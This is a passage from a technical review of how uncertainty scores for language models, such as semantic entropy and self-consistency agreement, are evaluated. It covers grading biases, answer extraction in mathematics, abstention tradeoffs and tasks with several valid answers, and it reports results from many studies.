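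Grading answers by their word overlap with a reference answer probably did little harm in 2023, when most answers were short. Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that this rule graded 96% correctly on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Stricter overlap rules hardly changed the TriviaQA results. On CoQA, requiring an exact match lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.767 to 0.675 and cut its lead over entropy based on wording from 0.014 to 0.002.

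Marking errors don't always favour one score over another. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random errors. If the marking is wrong for a random share p of the answers, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half of the answers are correct and 10% of all answers are marked wrongly, an AUROC of 0.79 falls to 0.73 and one of 0.69 falls to 0.65. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same.

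The ranking of confidence scores can change when a score shares a bias with the method used to mark answers right or wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, using length as their main example. Sequence probability is lower for long answers, and marking by word overlap tends to count them as wrong. When a correct long answer gets low confidence and is marked wrong, the evaluation wrongly credits the score with detecting an error.

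Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores on four models and four question sets, using seven different rules to mark the answers. The ranking of the scores changed with the rule. Answer length, used as a measure of uncertainty, was competitive when answers were marked by word overlap but came last when a language model judged them. The language-model judges agreed best with human marks for 450 answers.

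*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the results depend on whether answers are graded with ROUGE-L or GPT-4o-mini. The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows AUROC averaged over Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. EigenScore and effective rank use the model's internal states, and perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Score | Llama, overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
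| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Entropy by wording | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |

With the language-model judge, semantic entropy moved from third place to first for Llama and from second to first for Mistral. The largest change was in perplexity's score for Mistral on Natural Questions, which fell 31%, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score instead of the original one.

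Semantic entropy's lead was sometimes small or absent. When the prompt included five solved examples, perplexity did slightly better than semantic entropy for Llama (0.784 against 0.773). The average length of the ten sampled answers, a score that ignores their content, reached 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Length did better here than Santilli and colleagues found with their judges. They used the length of a single answer and asked for one sentence, which may have left less variation in length.

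There is strong evidence against marking answers by word overlap, but the human check in *The Illusion of Progress* overstates the problem. The 200 answers in the check deliberately included many that word overlap and the language-model judge marked differently. Human annotators agreed with about 40% of the "wrong" marks from word overlap and 74% of those from the judge, so the judge also made many mistakes on these hard cases.

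A judge's marks also vary with its prompt, the model used and from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the measured AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Many of the differences between scores in this field are smaller than that. Averaging four varied judges' results halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges brought little further benefit.

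They also tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the most favourable marking rule. They ranked 14 scores on sets of questions, first using the average of several judges and then using the rule most favourable to each score. Semantic entropy without length normalisation ranked in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons with the average judge and 33.3% with the best rule. The length-normalised version did so in 56.2% with the average judge and 66.7% with the best rule. Its 56.2% was the highest of any score with the average judge, so its good results don't depend on choosing a favourable marking rule.

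Using related language models to group answers and to mark them could introduce another shared bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that a score may look too good if the same model helps compute it and also judges whether answers are correct. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to group answers and GPT-4 to mark them in their sentence-length experiments. Both models come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes about which answers are equivalent.

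### What refusing uncertain questions gains

A system can use semantic entropy to withhold its least certain answers. Seifi and colleagues measured how many questions a system could answer with an error rate of at most 20%. Their models answered 61% of questions correctly on average. The table gives the average results as approximate numbers per 100 questions.

| System | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
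| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses semantic entropy | 33 | 8 | 28 | 31 |
| Uses kernel language entropy | 37 | 9 | 24 | 30 |
| Has a perfect score | 61 | 15 | 0 | 24 |

Using semantic entropy to decide which questions to refuse cuts the error rate from 39% to 20%. But the system then answers only 41 questions and withholds almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. A perfect score would let it answer 76 questions at the same error rate. Using a better model helps more than using a better score. Averaged over three scores, the share of questions a system could answer ranged from 20% for the weakest of the twelve models to 61% for the strongest.

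Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose each cut-off after seeing which answers were wrong, while a real system has to set it in advance. In another test, Seifi and colleagues used a small sample of questions to set one cut-off for each model and score, then applied it to all the question sets. A decision was right if the system flagged a wrong answer or accepted a correct one. Semantic entropy made the right decision 67% of the time, compared with 61% for accepting every answer. For sentence-length answers, it did worse than accepting every answer, at 65% compared with 69%.

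Instead of refusing, a system can pass the question to a stronger model. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested this with models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, most of which tested common sense or school science. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, the average token entropy was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong, so it couldn't show which questions to pass on. Semantic entropy from five sampled answers was more useful. Passing on the questions it marked as uncertain raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average when the larger model came from a different family, and by 6.8 points when it came from the same family.

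Much of that gain came from the quality of the larger model. The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, gained 26 points when the system passed questions to Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 points when it passed them to a larger SmolLM2. Mudgal did not test sending every question to the larger model, so the results don't show how much semantic entropy contributed. Some tests used as few as 20 questions. On one set, SmolLM2-360M alone scored 70% in one experiment and 40% in another, a difference larger than the average gain. The method failed for Gemma3-1B because the model gave the same wrong answers every time, so the system did not pass those questions on.

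## Grouping final answers to mathematics problems

Judging whether two answers mean the same thing is much easier in mathematics, because software can compare final answers exactly even when the solutions differ in every line. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, use a problem about Henry, who stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. One sampled solution computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, which also gives 25. A third leaves out the second stop and gives 60 − 20 = 40. Comparing the final numbers is enough to put the first two solutions in one meaning group and the third in another.

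### Comparing two final answers

The equivalence rule for mathematics has three steps:

1. **Extract.** The prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed form, such as after the words "The answer is" or inside a box. The software discards the rest of the solution.
2. **Normalise.** The software removes differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs that a rule-based checker can wrongly treat as different, such as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", or an interval that ends in "+∞" and one that ends in "∞".
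3. **Compare.** If the two strings still differ, the software computes their values. The answers 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 all equal 0.5, so they form one group.

For answers that contain variables, the checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses SymPy, an algebra program, to put the same numbers into both expressions and compare the results. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 both give 16 at x = 3. The checker should try several values, because expressions that aren't equivalent can still agree at one, as x² and 2x do at x = 2. Even then, a match shows only that the expressions agree at the values tried. The checker could instead try to rearrange one expression into the other, but this can be slow or fail.

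Whoever writes the grouping rule must decide how to handle units and rounding. If the software strips units, "25 miles" and "25 kilometres" fall into one group. If it keeps them, "25" and "25 miles" fall into separate groups, even if the question asked for miles. To allow for rounding, the rule can match answers within a tolerance. Unlike exact equality, this kind of matching isn't transitive, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. With a tolerance of 0.005, 0.330 matches 0.334 and 0.334 matches 0.338, but 0.330 doesn't match 0.338.

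Researchers mostly test these checkers by comparing model answers with reference answers, which is the same task as comparing two sampled answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but that they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one widely used checker recognised between 86% and 95% of correct answers, depending on the problem set. When these checkers group sampled answers, their most common error will therefore be to put equivalent answers in separate groups, which makes the model look less certain than it is.

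The order of a checker's steps can matter too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that parses the model's answer, compares it with the reference answer as a string, and runs a fuller mathematical comparison only if the strings differ. The developers found that parsing the reference answer directly could change the expression, so they had to put it in a box before parsing it.

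### When the software misreads an answer

Suppose a model solves Henry's problem ten times and gets 25 every time. Nine solutions end with "The answer is 25." The tenth adds a check after that sentence, "20 + 25 + 15 = 60." If the software takes the last number in the text, it reads the tenth answer as 60. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 and the top-group share falls from 1 to 0.9, as they would if the model had got one answer wrong.

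Sometimes the software finds no answer at all, perhaps because the solution reached the length limit. If seven solutions give 25 and three have no readable answer, the score depends on how the software treats those three:

| Treatment of unreadable answers | Entropy | Top-group share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 0 | 1.0 |
| Put them in one shared group | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| Give each its own group | 0.94 | 0.7 |

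None of these options is always right. Dropping the three unfinished solutions avoids false disagreement, but a failure to finish may be a sign that the problem is hard. Putting them in one group counts the three failures as agreeing with one another.

These failures are common enough to distort results. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Excluding responses that matched no option reduced the number to four.

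### Choosing an answer by majority

Self-consistency, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. In symbols, for final answers a₁ to aₘ, it picks the answer *a* that maximises

Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is one if the two answers match and zero otherwise. The count estimates the total probability of every solution that leads to *a*. Semantic entropy uses the same totals, with all solutions that end in one number as a meaning group. Self-consistency picks the largest group as the answer, while semantic entropy and top-group share measure how strongly that group dominates. A system can do both with one set of samples.

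Taking the majority answer made the models of 2022 much more accurate. The table compares one solution, generated by always taking the most probable token, with the majority answer from 40 sampled solutions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and SVAMP contains simpler ones.

| Model | GSM8K, one | GSM8K, majority | SVAMP, one | SVAMP, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 19.4% |
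| LaMDA 137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 79.0% | 86.6% |

Weighting the votes by probability didn't help. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.1% with length-normalised weights, about the same as with a plain count, but only 59.9% with raw probabilities. The normalised probabilities of different solutions were so similar that they hardly changed the vote. This fits the later finding that discrete semantic entropy does about as well as the weighted version.

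Wang and colleagues also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using this share to measure uncertainty. This was early evidence that agreement could serve as a confidence score, though they reported no AUROC.

Voting raises accuracy less now because models make fewer mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for four models that reason at length and by 3.5 points for four that don't. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

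### Arithmetic without written working

In the 2024 *Nature* study, semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 includes results on SVAMP, a dataset of mathematics word problems. The one-sentence answers left little room for working, and Farquhar and colleagues grouped them by entailment instead of comparing numbers.

Later results on SVAMP with similar methods vary widely. With ten samples, Raveendran and colleagues measured 0.698 for Falcon 7B Instruct and 0.878 for LLaMA 2 7B. For the Falcon model, plain entropy by wording scored slightly higher (0.732) than semantic entropy, though the difference is within the margin of error. They prompted the models for the briefest possible answer and capped it at 50 tokens. Results for these older models provide little evidence about models that write out a solution first.

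### Agreement in reasoning models

Reasoning models are post-trained models that write a long chain of thought before answering. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They drew ten solutions to each problem and repeatedly took random subsets of two, five or eight. They graded the majority answer and compared two scores, the top-group share and the confidence the model stated when asked. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. AIME is a difficult American high-school contest, and MMLU-Pro Math consists of multiple-choice questions.

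| Score | Samples | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro Math | AIME 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-group share | 2 | 0.633 | 0.661 | 0.826 |
| Top-group share | 5 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.859 |
| Top-group share | 8 | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.900 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.687 | 0.787 | 0.664 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.777 | 0.855 | 0.895 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0.941 |

With two samples, which can only agree or disagree,

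AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

where *a* is the chance that two samples agree when the marked answer is right and *b* is the chance when it is wrong. An AUROC of 0.661 therefore means that agreement is 32 percentage points more common for right answers. Adding the model's stated confidence helps to separate questions that would otherwise tie, which may be why the average of the two scores did so well with only two samples. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro Math, it matched or beat eight samples of agreement alone.

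Agreement worked best on AIME, which has the hardest problems, but those figures are uncertain because there are only 60 problems across the two years. On GSM8K, agreement was barely useful for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with an AUROC of 0.570 from two samples and 0.597 from eight.

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) compares self-consistency with a score based on semantic uncertainty. The table shows their AUROCs.

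| Problems | Model | Self-consistency | Semantic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Synth | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.989 | 0.927 |
| Math-Synth | DeepSeek R1 | 0.899 | 0.502 |
| Math-Synth | gpt-oss-20b | 0.958 | 0.638 |
| Math-Synth | Amazon Nova Premier | 0.948 | 0.807 |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-20b | 0.694 | 0.460 |
| AIME 2024 | gpt-oss-20b | 1.000 | 0.681 |

Self-consistency was ahead in every row, and the semantic score was close to chance in two of them. This may be because a general judge of meaning reacts to differences between solutions that have the same final answer. If so, the result supports comparing only the final answers in mathematics.

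Writing out long reasoning may make agreement slightly less informative. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so each model could be compared with itself. With eight samples per problem on MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without it for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 0.939 and 0.956 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The gap was larger on four other problem sets combined, but it did not appear on every set. Del and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied how much gpt-oss-20b reasoned.

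Althoubi also found a strong alternative that needs only one solution, which is to treat shorter solutions as more confident. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 across eight models, since harder problems tend to take longer solutions. It was much less reliable on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.521 to 0.798.

All these comparisons assume that the samples are independent. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) studies a method that develops many solutions in parallel and repeatedly replaces weak partial solutions with copies of stronger ones. The finished solutions often share their opening steps, so they tend to agree even when they are wrong. In eight runs, the entropy of their final answers had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.72, while the probability of the solution had one of 0.78 to 0.81. A system that reuses opening steps to save computation should not treat agreement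 between its solutions as agreement between independent attempts.

### How answer entropy falls during a solution

Researchers can also measure answer entropy partway through a solution. They cut the solution at regular points, have the model finish it several times from each cut, and group the final answers. Suppose that after the first line of Henry's problem, half of the continuations end in the correct answer, 25, and half end in 40, which gives an entropy of 0.69. Perhaps 90% will end in 25 if the next line correctly places the second stop at mile 45, or 90% in 40 if the next line is "60 − 20 = 40". The entropy falls to 0.33 in both cases, so a fall shows only that the model is settling on an answer, which may be wrong.

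Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when falling entropy does track correctness. Their condition is that, among the steps that lower the entropy, the log-probability of the correct answer rises on average:

E[ln p(correct | after the step) − ln p(correct | before the step)] > 0

The correct step above adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the wrong step subtracts 1.61. If these were the only kinds of step, the assumption would hold only when more than 73% of them were correct. A confident move away from the right answer lowers its log probability by more than an equally confident move towards it adds.

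Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict ordinary text won't necessarily satisfy this condition, because much of that text isn't correct reasoning. Training on worked solutions with correct answers should help, as should rewarding correct answers.

They tested the idea on 16 models, sampling 16 continuations from each cut. For each solution, they measured the correlation between the answer entropy and −ln p of the correct answer. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. The table shows averages for some of the models.

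| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Post-training usually strengthened the correlation, although the Qwen base models already had a positive one on GSM8K. In a separate experiment, training the base version of Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K solutions raised its correlation from negative to positive, which supports a causal role for training. The order of the reasoning also matters. Shuffling the tokens of each partial solution lowered the correlation for a post-trained Qwen model from 0.74 to about zero.

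The paper attributes the weak results on MATH to the problems being hard for smaller models. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the 600-token limit may matter more, because such models normally write much longer solutions. A solution cut off by the limit has no final answer, and the study puts all unreadable answers in one group. The entropy could therefore fall simply because more continuations are cut off.

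These correlations are also only indirect evidence for the assumption. Testing it directly would mean measuring every step of many solutions, which the researchers thought would take too many resources. Further reasoning doesn't always lower the entropy. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point raised the entropy of its answers and lowered its accuracy.

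### Few errors left to detect

A confidence score is hard to test on problems that a model nearly always solves. If a model solves 27 of the 30 problems in one year's AIME, each of its three errors determines a third of the AUROC, so a perfect score like the 1.000 above may reflect only a few errors. Even MATH-500 has only 25 problems, out of 500, on which Qwen3-8B with reasoning gave two or more wrong answers in eight attempts.

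Marking errors distort the measured AUROC more when the model makes few real errors. Suppose a model answers 970 of 1,000 problems correctly, but the checker recognises only 95% of the correct answers. It will mark about 79 answers wrong, including about 49 correct ones. If agreement has a true AUROC of 0.90, and the rejected correct answers have the same distribution of agreement scores as the other correct answers, the measured AUROC will be about 0.65. With 500 real errors instead of 30, the same checker would lower it only to about 0.88.

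The 49 answers could well have high agreement, because a model may write the same unusual notation every time. *Checking the Checkers* reports that checker errors are correlated across eight solutions to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may partly explain this. The review also describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. If a strong model seems to make many high-agreement errors, it is worth reading some of them first.

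### Same number, different reasoning

Agreement is good evidence only if wrong solutions tend to lead to different numbers. Wang and colleagues assumed that they do, but different mistakes can lead to the same number. In Henry's problem, a solution that subtracts only the first 20 miles gives 40, and so does one that correctly finds 25 and then adds the last 15 miles. Solutions with these two mistakes would form one group, even though they share no faulty step.

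Althoubi measured how often this happens. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which nₐ give the number *a*, the chance that two wrong answers match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If three of five wrong answers are 40 and the other two are different numbers, C is 0.3. Reasoning makes wrong answers less common but more likely to match each other. On MATH-500, the average C for Qwen3-8B was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without it. On AIME, the averages were 0.26 and 0.14. C was also higher with reasoning for the larger model, and when the comparison used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

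Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out how much agreement guarantees that the most common answer is right. Suppose that the most common wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so agreement above 1/L is enough, provided that the samples reflect the true probabilities. When wrong answers are split evenly between two numbers, the threshold is 0.5. If every mistake leads to the same number, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

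They estimated L for three models that read charts. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 0.67 to 0.75. About half of those cases had a lower L, so these thresholds are not guarantees. Estimating L also requires problems with known answers, and a value from one kind of problem may not apply to another.

A correct answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city called Albany. One sampled solution compares two slightly inaccurate population figures and still reaches the correct answer, "no". Comparing only final answers doesn't detect such errors, which matters if someone intends to reuse the working.

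On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi estimates their number by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random. Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. Under that assumption, it knew about 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, so 53% of its correct answers were lucky. No score based on the model's own output could separate these from wrong guesses, which limits AUROC to 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. Open-ended mathematics problems have far more possible answers, so lucky guesses are much rarer.

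Checking the steps can catch some errors that agreement misses. The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* extracts mathematical claims while the model is still writing and tests them numerically. It intervenes only when a claim fails, and lets the model continue if it can't evaluate the claim in time. The numerical test would catch "60 − 20 = 30" in a single solution, but not "60 − 20 = 40" in Henry's problem, because the arithmetic there is right even though the calculation doesn't answer the question.

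### Proofs

Proofs have no final answer that software could usefully compare. Every attempt to prove a statement ends with that statement, so grouping by conclusion would put valid and invalid proofs together and always give an entropy of zero. Grouping by method would separate a valid proof by induction from a valid proof by contradiction, making the model look uncertain even though both attempts succeeded.

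Wang and colleagues limit self-consistency to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. They suggest it could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two outputs agree or contradict each other. Such a measure would not be enough for proofs, because ten attempts could all rely on the same false step. A person or a proof-checking program has to verify each proof, and one verified proof is enough however many other attempts failed.

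## Puzzles, programs and tasks with several valid answers

Many tasks have more than one correct answer. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Suppose a model receives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its four sampled answers are 1×2×3×4, 4×3×2×1, (1+2+3)×4 and 4×(3+1+2). All four are correct, but their entropy depends on the rule for deciding which answers are equivalent.

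| Two answers match if they | Groups | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are the same string | 4 | 1.39 |
| are the same solution up to reordering | 2 | 0.69 |
| are both valid or both invalid | 1 | 0 |

The first rule measures how much the model varies its notation, the second measures how many different solutions it finds, and the third measures how reliably it follows the rules of the game. Only the third concerns correctness, but it can also mislead because it groups wrong answers together. The answers (1+4)×(2+3), (1+2)×(3+4), (1+2)×3×4 and 1×2+3×4 are all wrong, so they also form one group with an entropy of zero.

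Grouping answers by value would separate these wrong answers, which equal 25, 21, 36 and 14, and keep the correct ones together. But software that can calculate the values can also check which answers equal 24, which makes the entropy unnecessary.

### Whole grids and single cells

An ordinary Sudoku has exactly one solution, so two different completed grids can't both be right. Grouping by whole grid treats two grids as different answers if even one cell differs. Suppose a puzzle has 51 empty cells, and each of ten sampled grids has one wrong digit, in a different cell each time. Grouping by grid gives ten groups and an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples. Grouping by cell gives an entropy of 0.33 for each of the ten affected cells and zero for the other 41, an average of 0.06. Taking the most common digit in each cell produces the correct solution.

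Averaging over cells works less well when errors are linked. Suppose five of the ten grids are correct, and the other five share a wrong guess that changes 20 cells. The entropy by grid is 0.69, because the answers split evenly between two grids. The average by cell is 0.27, but it would be 0.54 if the guess changed 40 cells. The average therefore depends on how many cells a guess changes as well as on how often the model makes it.

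Grouping sampled solutions by the whole grid is better for deciding whether to trust a completed puzzle, since a single wrong digit makes the solution wrong. Grouping by cell is more useful for finding where the solutions differ.

### How people and models choose among solutions

In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) compared the solutions that people and models choose when several are correct. Their main experiment used 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families, with three to eight solutions per puzzle. Each family needed its own rule for deciding when two solutions count as the same.

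| Family | Task | Two answers match if they have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Make 24 from four numbers | the same calculation, up to reordering and regrouping |
| Maze | Find a shortest path | the same sequence of moves |
| Rooks | Place rooks so that none share a row or column | the same set of squares |
| Minesweeper | Pick a cell that must be safe, or must be a mine | the same cell |
| Sudoku | Pick an empty cell where a given digit is allowed | the same cell |

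These rules involve judgment. The arithmetic rule treats a−(b−c) and a−b+c as the same solution but separates 1×2×3×4 from 2×3×4÷1, though many people would call them the same idea. The Sudoku task is easier than an ordinary Sudoku, because the chosen cell only has to be legal at that moment and need not lead to a complete solution.

The researchers collected answers from 104 people, who each attempted every puzzle. They also sampled 100 answers per puzzle from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at low reasoning effort and with each company's default sampling settings. They discarded wrong answers, then divided the entropy of the rest by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of solutions. The result is 0 if every answer is the same solution and 1 if all solutions are equally common.

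| Family | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People's solutions were the most varied in every family. In Sudoku, GPT chose the same cell almost every time. For comparison, a model that gave one of five possible solutions 99 times out of 100 and another once would score 0.03.

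The entropy here covers only valid answers, and between 98.0% and 99.9% of the models' answers were valid, depending on the model, the settings and the set of puzzles. Low entropy therefore doesn't mean that a model is more likely to be right. In Sudoku, GPT's entropy of 0.02 and Claude's of 0.42 describe how strongly each model favours one correct cell over the others. Low entropy does make a model's next answer easy to predict. Agreement between different models can also come from shared preferences. GPT and Claude had the same most common solution in 95% of the Sudoku puzzles, although every puzzle had at least three solutions.

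A model with low entropy on a puzzle may still choose differently when the same puzzle is presented another way. Wang, Insulla and Montanari showed models some Minesweeper and Sudoku boards in mirror image, then mapped the answers back to the original cells. The set of solutions was the same, but the models' choices shifted considerably. Repeatedly sampling from a single prompt can't detect this instability.

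The comparison with people is also limited because the experiment compares many people answering once with one model answering many times. If each person always chose the same solution, but different people chose different ones, the group would have high entropy even though each person was consistent. When people solved two transformed versions of the same puzzle in a row, their two answers were related, which suggests that individuals vary less than the group does. However, they may just have remembered their previous answer.

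Merging groups never raises ordinary entropy, but it can raise normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. If a puzzle has three solutions with shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the normalised entropy is 0.63. Merging the second and third solutions leaves an even split between two groups, which raises it to 1. Normalised values therefore depend on how finely the researchers divided the solutions, so comparisons between puzzle families are less reliable than comparisons within one.

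### Consistent answers to ambiguous sequences

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can choose consistently and still give weight to other correct answers. The researchers gave OpenAI models number sequences with several valid continuations. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one permitted rule and with 15 under another. They asked for the next number and, in a separate prompt, for the rule, then checked whether the rule produced the number. They generated all answers at temperature 0, so the test measured consistency between the two questions, without repeated sampling.

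The answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. If the models had chosen at random among valid answers, the expected rate would have been 9% to 15%. But text-davinci-003, the only one of the three whose token probabilities the researchers could see, usually ranked the other correct continuations above every incorrect one. This test uses only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the model would give an alternative in repeated sampling. An alternative with a probability of 0.01 would pass if every wrong number had a lower probability.

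### How many answers a prompt allows

Some prompts allow far more answers than a puzzle does. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation space size*, define a model's generation space as the set of outputs with different meanings that it could produce for a prompt. They distinguish this from the set of correct outputs. The generation space is too large if the model names a different "fastest land animal" each time, and too small if it writes almost the same poem on every request.

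"Write an email" clearly allows more acceptable answers than "Write an email to Dan", even though nobody can count them all. Yu and colleagues built 9,300 pairs of prompts like these, one broader than the other, and tested how often various scores were higher for the broader prompt (guessing would be right half the time). They drew ten answers per prompt from five post-trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

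| Score | Pairs ranked correctly, range over five models |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 48–58% |
| Word overlap between answers | 52–67% |
| EigenScore with a separate embedding model | 59–75% |

Semantic entropy hardly did better than guessing. One likely reason is that ten emails almost always have ten different meanings, so both prompts have the maximum entropy for ten answers, or close to it. EigenScore uses the spread of the answers' embeddings, so it can still rise when the answers are further apart.

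The test can't fully tell whether the score or the model is at fault, though. If a model asked to "name a land animal" always says "lion", semantic entropy is correctly zero, but the test counts this as a failure because many animals would be acceptable. Yu and colleagues assume that each model's range of answers roughly matches the correct range, but they also cite evidence that post-training narrows the model's range.

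### When the groups already encode correctness

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested entropy over final answers on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 30 instructions with a rule, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and the researchers marked the majority answer.

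| Task | Wrong majority answers | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions with a rule | 30 of 120 | 0.963 |
| Word problems | 12 of 200 | 0.680 |
| Multiple choice | 59 of 200 | 0.656 |

Agreement's high score of 0.963 comes from an unusual equivalence rule. The software grouped answers to word problems by their number and multiple-choice answers by their letter. For instructions with a rule, it sorted answers into "satisfied" and "not satisfied" according to whether they obeyed the rule. These groups are the same labels that determine whether an answer is correct.

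Suppose a prompt asks for a sentence about the weather with no digits, and three of five sampled sentences obey the rule. The entropy is 0.67, which flags the prompt as uncertain. But computing it already involves checking which sentences obey the rule, so the software could simply return one of those three. Using this check to mark the answers directly would give an AUROC of 1 by definition. Entropy loses information because it is zero both when all five sentences obey the rule and when all five break it. The high AUROC therefore depends on the models rarely breaking the same rule in all five samples.

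Grouping the sentences by meaning would have been a different test. Five sentences about rain, snow, fog, wind and sunshine could all be valid, but they would form five groups with an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five answers. The 0.963 is therefore not evidence that agreement in meaning predicts whether an answer obeys a rule.

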